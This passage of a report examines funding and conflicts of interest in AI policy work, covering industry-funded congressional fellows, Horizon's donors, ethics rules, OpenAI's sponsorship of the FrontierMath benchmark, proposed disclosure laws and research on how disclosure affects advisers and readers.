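*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), a second Politico article published that December, reported on fellows with direct industry funding. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has paid for science fellows in government for 50 years, had placed six AI fellows in the Senate. They worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee.

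Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the money for these fellows, according to AAAS. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. The article does not give each company's contribution. The only exact sum in it is $150,000 from Horizon, which Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds".

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed the programme to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, then asked friends who ran AI companies to contribute. He was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI at the time, but said he acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in either decision.

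Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. A spokesperson for the committee's chair, Sherrod Brown, answered that Brown would always stand up to industry. An aide to Wyden praised earlier AAAS fellows but said congressional offices would need fewer outside fellows if they had more money for staff.

AAAS had the clearer commercial conflict, because companies that Congress might regulate helped pay for the staff working on the rules. But those companies supplied only about a third of the money, and AAAS named them and disclosed their combined share. Horizon had no known corporate donor in 2022, but it depended entirely on one philanthropic network and, when asked, did not disclose the network's share of its funding.

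TechCongress, another fellowship programme, tries to avoid both problems. Its founder, Travis Moore, had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill when he was a congressional aide. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman was the programme's first funder, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It also avoids fellowships on a single technology, and Moore is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. He argues that fellows with technical knowledge help Congress resist industry pressure.

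The December article's bluntest criticism was of fellowships that openly named their sponsors. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center policy group, called the arrangement probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. Both companies said they had no say in choosing the fellows or offices.

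Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute raised a problem that disclosure can't solve, which is that Congress keeps losing fellows' expertise because they usually leave within a year or two. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay, but fewer than a third could.

### What the law and the ethics rules require

The October article said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies, and Fortune (2023) repeated the claim. The Act's definition of "Federal agency", published on GovInfo, covers executive agencies, military departments and courts. It also covers legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and the Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies". It does not mention congressional committees or members' offices. Politico's explanation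 therefore fits federal agencies but probably not Congress, where the House and Senate have their own rules on fellows paid by outside groups.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the supervising senator must determine that a fellowship mainly benefits the fellow's education and isn't mainly a way to get the office's work done. The supervisor must then report who pays the fellow and how much. The committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) is due when a fellow has served more than four weeks at eight or more hours a week, then every quarter and when the fellowship ends.

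Full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Those who earn enough must disclose their own finances. The threshold was $132,552 in 2021, slightly more than the $130,000 base salary Horizon offers ordinary fellows for 2027.

The Senate Ethics Manual bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of "the individual company or industry providing such funding", as quoted in POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict.

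The House Ethics Committee says fellows should not have duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization", apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. The sponsor should be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing, and members may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. But the House had no public reporting requirement like the Senate's when POGO reviewed the rules for *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, which covers forms filed up to July 2018.

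Whether a Horizon fellow may work on an AI bill depends on who counts as the sponsor. If only Horizon counts, the bill brings no obvious benefit to the sponsor, a training organisation that reported no lobbying in 2022. If Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also count, a conflict is much easier to argue because of Open Philanthropy's policy aims and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. The quoted rules do not settle this, and POGO found no requirement for a fellowship programme to disclose its own donors. The AAAS fellows are harder to defend under the Senate rule, which explicitly mentions the industry that provides the funding.

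Offices have also followed the rules poorly. POGO found that about 14 percent of 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's income. It also checked 230 Senate placements in AAAS's alumni directory for 2008 to 2018 and could find both required forms for only 30 percent. Some fellows wrote "AAAS" on the form although another organisation paid them. POGO also found that one fellow received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society and worked on an energy bill that would probably have helped the society's members. The society said it complied with all ethics rules.

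These figures predate Horizon and don't measure how well its fellows' hosts comply. POGO also sponsors congressional fellows. It posts each fellow's stipend and host office online, along with the fellow's agreement not to work on issues that benefit POGO.

### Horizon since 2023

By 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni. It says over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so its influence on who works in AI policy can continue after it stops paying their salaries. For 2027 it is adding senior fellows, typically people with at least 12 years' experience, who may advise senior decision-makers. It also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in executive branch offices.

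Congress still has few AI specialists of its own. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, in October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ a staffer who worked only on AI.

Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). This policy excludes gifts from AI companies but not from their founders, staff or investors. It is unclear whether Horizon publishes its donors' names.

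Funders' tax returns show a change in how Horizon receives its money. The table combines Horizon's totals from Siviq with the grants that Grantable lists. The 2023 total covers only contributions and comes from Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, while the 2024 total covers all revenue.

| Year | Horizon's total | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | Sponsors of donor-advised funds | Other named funders | Not traced |
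|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $11.94 million | None | None | None |
| 2023 | $3.93 million | None listed | $5,000 | $135,000 | $3.79 million |
| 2024 | $13.09 million | None listed | $11.23 million | $0.32 million | $1.55 million |

The table leaves out $6.45 million that Grantable attributes to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. The known grants already account for all of Horizon's contributions that year, and $6.45 million is more than its contributions for all of 2023. Grantable may have the year or the recipient wrong.

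In 2024 about 86 percent of Horizon's revenue came through charities that sponsor donor-advised funds, assuming the funders' financial years match Horizon's. National Philanthropic Trust supplied $7.5 million, with the purpose recorded only as "health", and Vanguard Charitable supplied $3.4 million. Good Ventures isn't on the 2024 list, but that doesn't show that Horizon became independent of Open Philanthropy. RAND's funder list includes a gift from National Philanthropic Trust that Coefficient Giving recommended, and some of Horizon's money may have come the same way.

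Horizon also funds other fellowship organisations. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, besides the $150,000 to AAAS. If TechCongress uses some of that money to pay a Senate fellow, the public form should name TechCongress but need not name Horizon, or the charity that sponsored the donor-advised fund, or the person who paid into the fund.

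## What critics ask for, and what disclosure can achieve

Since the Horizon articles, reporters have raised similar complaints about other groups. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that a UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Critics agree that the public should know more about who pays, but they want different remedies, and a group can meet one demand while ignoring the rest.

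### What each demand would change

Naming every donor would matter most at groups that publish no list of funders, such as IAPS and the American Enterprise Institute. It would change little at CSET, where the anonymous donors gave small sums.

With exact sums, readers could better judge how much CSET and RAND depend on their largest funders. The Council on Foreign Relations, like CSET, has a top funding tier with no upper limit, but for corporate members that tier starts at just $100,000, according to the Quincy Institute.

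Naming the donor behind an intermediary would help most with RAND's list and Horizon's recent income. But a recipient can only name donors it knows about, and donor-advised funds let donors stay anonymous even to the groups they support. A think tank that wanted to meet this demand in full would have to refuse gifts whose donors it couldn't identify.

Other critics want funders named in each publication or testimony. Giorgio Monti, a competition law professor and fellow at the Center for Regulation in Europe, told ProMarket that the think tank already lists the funders of each project. The Quincy Institute wants the Senate to adopt witness forms like the House's, and wants both chambers to ask about relevant private money and penalise seriously misleading answers.

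Critics who want fellows barred from work that touches a funder's interests are asking for recusal, which disclosure does not provide. A Horizon fellow could tell everyone in the office that Open Philanthropy funds the fellowship and still draft an AI bill, which is what Tim Stretton of POGO objected to. The effect of a recusal rule would depend on what counts as an interest. A rule covering only financial stakes in companies would affect few foundation-funded fellows. A rule that also covered funders' policy aims could keep Horizon's AI fellows out of AI policy altogether, and Congress would lose the expertise it took them on for.

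### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Demands for donor disclosure can miss money that a group earns from clients. One example is OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark of unpublished problems. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests.

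Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25 percent of the benchmark's problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

In January 2025 a writer complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper had not mentioned OpenAI. The writer, whom Meyer (2025) identified in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* as an Epoch AI contractor, also said that many of the people who worked on the problems had not known about the funding.

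Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied on the forum that "we made a mistake" and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI later acknowledged that, although it could not name OpenAI, the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, but many of the mathematicians heard nothing about company money.

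The revised paper in December named OpenAI and thanked it for its "support", but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Anyone judging o3's score needed to know about that access more than about the payment. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the material. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

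After this episode, Epoch AI committed to telling contributors, as well as the public, about industry sponsorship and data access. The sum OpenAI paid is still unpublished, though one LessWrong commenter estimated from job advertisements and payment rates that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Our funding* discloses a $70,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in March 2025 to improve the same benchmark.

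### A proposed US law and the European register

The Quincy Institute wants Congress to require every nonprofit that seeks to influence public policy to publicly disclose all corporate, US government and foreign government donors who give more than $10,000. Under its proposed law, the Justice Department could impose civil penalties on think tanks that did not comply. Two earlier bills, the Think Tank Transparency Act and the Fighting Foreign Influence Act, dealt only with foreign-government money.

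As worded, the proposal would cover Microsoft's gifts to a think tank but not grants from Good Ventures, because it omits private foundations. It also omits individuals, so the founder of an AI company could personally give millions without appearing on any list. These omissions leave a large gap in disclosure for AI policy, where foundations and wealthy individuals supply most of the known money.

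OpenAI itself makes this distinction between the company and its leaders. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna supported the political group Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also says that groups advocating on AI should "be honest about whom they represent".

The proposal might not cover fellowship programmes, which could argue that they train people and do not seek to influence policy, as Horizon has said of itself. A law about "donors" might also not cover clients, although the Quincy Institute's own funding totals include what the US government pays RAND for its work.

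The European Union already has a partly mandatory system. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, think tanks and other groups that try to influence EU policy must join the Transparency Register before they can do certain things, such as meet a commissioner. Those that don't represent commercial interests must declare their total budget and their main types of funding. They must also name each contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of the budget, and state the amount. A group that breaks the rules can lose its place on the register and the access that depends on it, but it does not face a fine.

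The EU rule does not exempt foundations or individuals, but it does exempt contributors who supply a small share of the budget. The table applies both sets of rules to payments to US groups, as if the EU rule covered them.

| Payment | Quincy Institute's proposal | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, $22.7 million | Not covered | Covered |
| National Philanthropic Trust to Horizon, $7.5 million | Not covered | Covered, but perhaps only under the trust's name |
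| Microsoft to CSET, $15,000 to $199,999 | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Jaan Tallinn to Epoch AI, $600,000 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| OpenAI to Epoch AI for FrontierMath, sum unpublished | Unclear, because OpenAI was a client | Unclear |

A law that kept the Quincy Institute's $10,000 threshold but covered every type of donor would require disclosure of all four gifts in the table, though the one to Horizon might appear only under the trust's name. The law would also have to cover clients to guarantee disclosure of OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath.

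The US government briefly tried tying disclosure to access. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked think tanks that wanted to deal with the State Department to disclose foreign-government funding prominently on their websites. The Biden administration dropped the request in 2023 without explaining why, according to the Quincy Institute.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Some donors want privacy because they fear harassment, and US constitutional law takes that fear into account. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the donor lists online. The charities that sued said their supporters had faced threats and violence. The Court held, by six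 votes to three, that the rule was not narrowly tailored to the state's aim of policing fraud, because California collected names from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them in investigations.

A law requiring publication of donors' names would burden them more than California's rule did, but it would serve a different purpose, which is to tell lawmakers and voters who pays for policy advice. The Supreme Court accepted a similar purpose in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), when it upheld disclosure rules for people who lobby Congress directly. The Quincy Institute's proposal could still be too broad, because "seeking to influence public policy" covers much more than direct lobbying. Its exclusion of individuals makes it easier to defend, since companies and governments have a weaker claim to privacy, but also exempts some of the most important funders of AI policy work. Naming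 individuals only if their donations exceed a high threshold would protect ordinary supporters while still covering people who give millions.

The On Think Tanks article accepts that think tanks under authoritarian governments may have good reason to fear that officials will use disclosures to bring legal cases against them. It argues that most North American think tanks have no such excuse.

Disclosure can also hurt the groups that do it. Politico could trace Horizon's first cohort partly because Open Philanthropy had published the grant and the fellows' names, while a group that publishes nothing is much harder to trace. A law that applied to every group would reduce this unfairness, but one that covered only some types of donor would create a new version of it, for example by requiring disclosure from groups with company money but not from groups with foundation money. A shared professional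 standard might help, but On Think Tanks points out that think tanks have no equivalent of journalists' ethics codes.

Critics can name a group's funder instead of addressing its work. A link between a group and Anthropic's allies does not show that the group's warnings about AI are wrong. The Quincy Institute concedes a similar point, writing that its data do not imply "any sort of causation" and that donors may pick think tanks that already agree with them. But a congressional aide can rarely redo a think tank's research, and knowing who paid for it helps the aide decide which claims to check and whom else to ask.

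Many think tanks that disclose little or nothing told the Quincy Institute that their scholars have complete intellectual independence. The institute replied that outsiders can't verify this without knowing who the funders are. Unlike a donor list, an independence policy can restrict what sponsors do, for example by barring them from commenting on drafts. The Atlantic Council let the Emirati ambassador, whose government was a donor, comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. The Center for Regulation in Europe gives sponsors its independence policy before they sign up, according to ProMarket.

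### How funders affect research

The most detailed study of funders' influence on think tanks concerns nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the donors of 45 leading foreign-policy and defence think tanks around the world. They found that 58 percent listed funding from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91 percent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56 percent from both. They write that every think tank took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages put the share at about 93 percent, which fits better with the abstract's "effectively all".

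These figures show only how common the funding is. To study its effects, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. One researcher had resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Direct censorship of this kind was rare, though all but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to deny future funding.

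Egeland and Pelopidas think funders have the most influence through what they call "perspective filtering". Funders decide which researchers and questions get money, so an analyst can believe everything in their own report and still have gotten the job because funders like their views.

The interviews show that these things happen, but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through other interviewees and did not intend the sample to be representative. They also did not compare the publications of think tanks that take such money with those of similar think tanks that refuse it.

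Filtering probably applies to AI policy better than censorship does. The nuclear study covers funders with a stake in keeping nuclear weapons and leaves to later research those who want to abolish them. Coefficient Giving has strong views about AI risk, and it can shape the field by funding people who already share those views, without asking to see a draft. It supplies most of the listed donations at some AI policy groups, and Egeland and Pelopidas expect a funder's influence to depend partly on its share of a group's budget.

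They also expect it to matter how long grants last and how easily a funder can withdraw them. One analyst felt freer because the main funder could not easily pull the money. This supports CSET's argument for long grants, at least until renewal is near. Having several donors did not clearly help. One interviewee thought it increased freedom, while another said conflicting donor interests had watered down the work.

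Egeland and Pelopidas recommend that research institutions disclose every donor and the size of each donation, but they don't think transparency is enough. They also want think tanks to refuse or limit money from funders with a stake in the results.

### How people react to a disclosure

Readers take conflicts of interest into account. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), John Barrios, Luigi Zingales and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they would trust research papers whose authors had various conflicts. Trust fell by more than a quarter on average, and the drop varied by type of conflict.

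This suggests that disclosing AI company money would change how readers judge a report. It doesn't show that they would judge it more accurately, because how much they should discount the report depends on how biased it is. Foundation money is also harder to adjust for than company money. A reader can guess what Nvidia would like a report on chip exports to conclude, but may have no idea what Coefficient Giving would prefer.

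Disclosure can also change how advisers behave, sometimes for the worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed to the estimators, and about $24 when it was.

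The estimators discounted the advice once they knew about the incentive, but not by enough. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

The effect should be weaker for think tank researchers than for these advisers. The researchers publish under their own names, rivals can check their work, and funders rarely pay them according to what a reader concludes. Think tank readers are more likely to repeat the estimators' mistake. A Senate aide who learns that a company paid for a report still has to guess how much to discount it, often with little time and no independent estimate.

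Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict in the first place. In later experiments, published in 2014 as *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, and their advice became less biased. A think tank has that choice if it can find other money. The Heritage Foundation, for example, told the Quincy Institute that it had stopped taking money from the defence industry to avoid even the perception of influence. A fellow in a Senate office usually does not have that choice, because the fellowship programme picks the funders.
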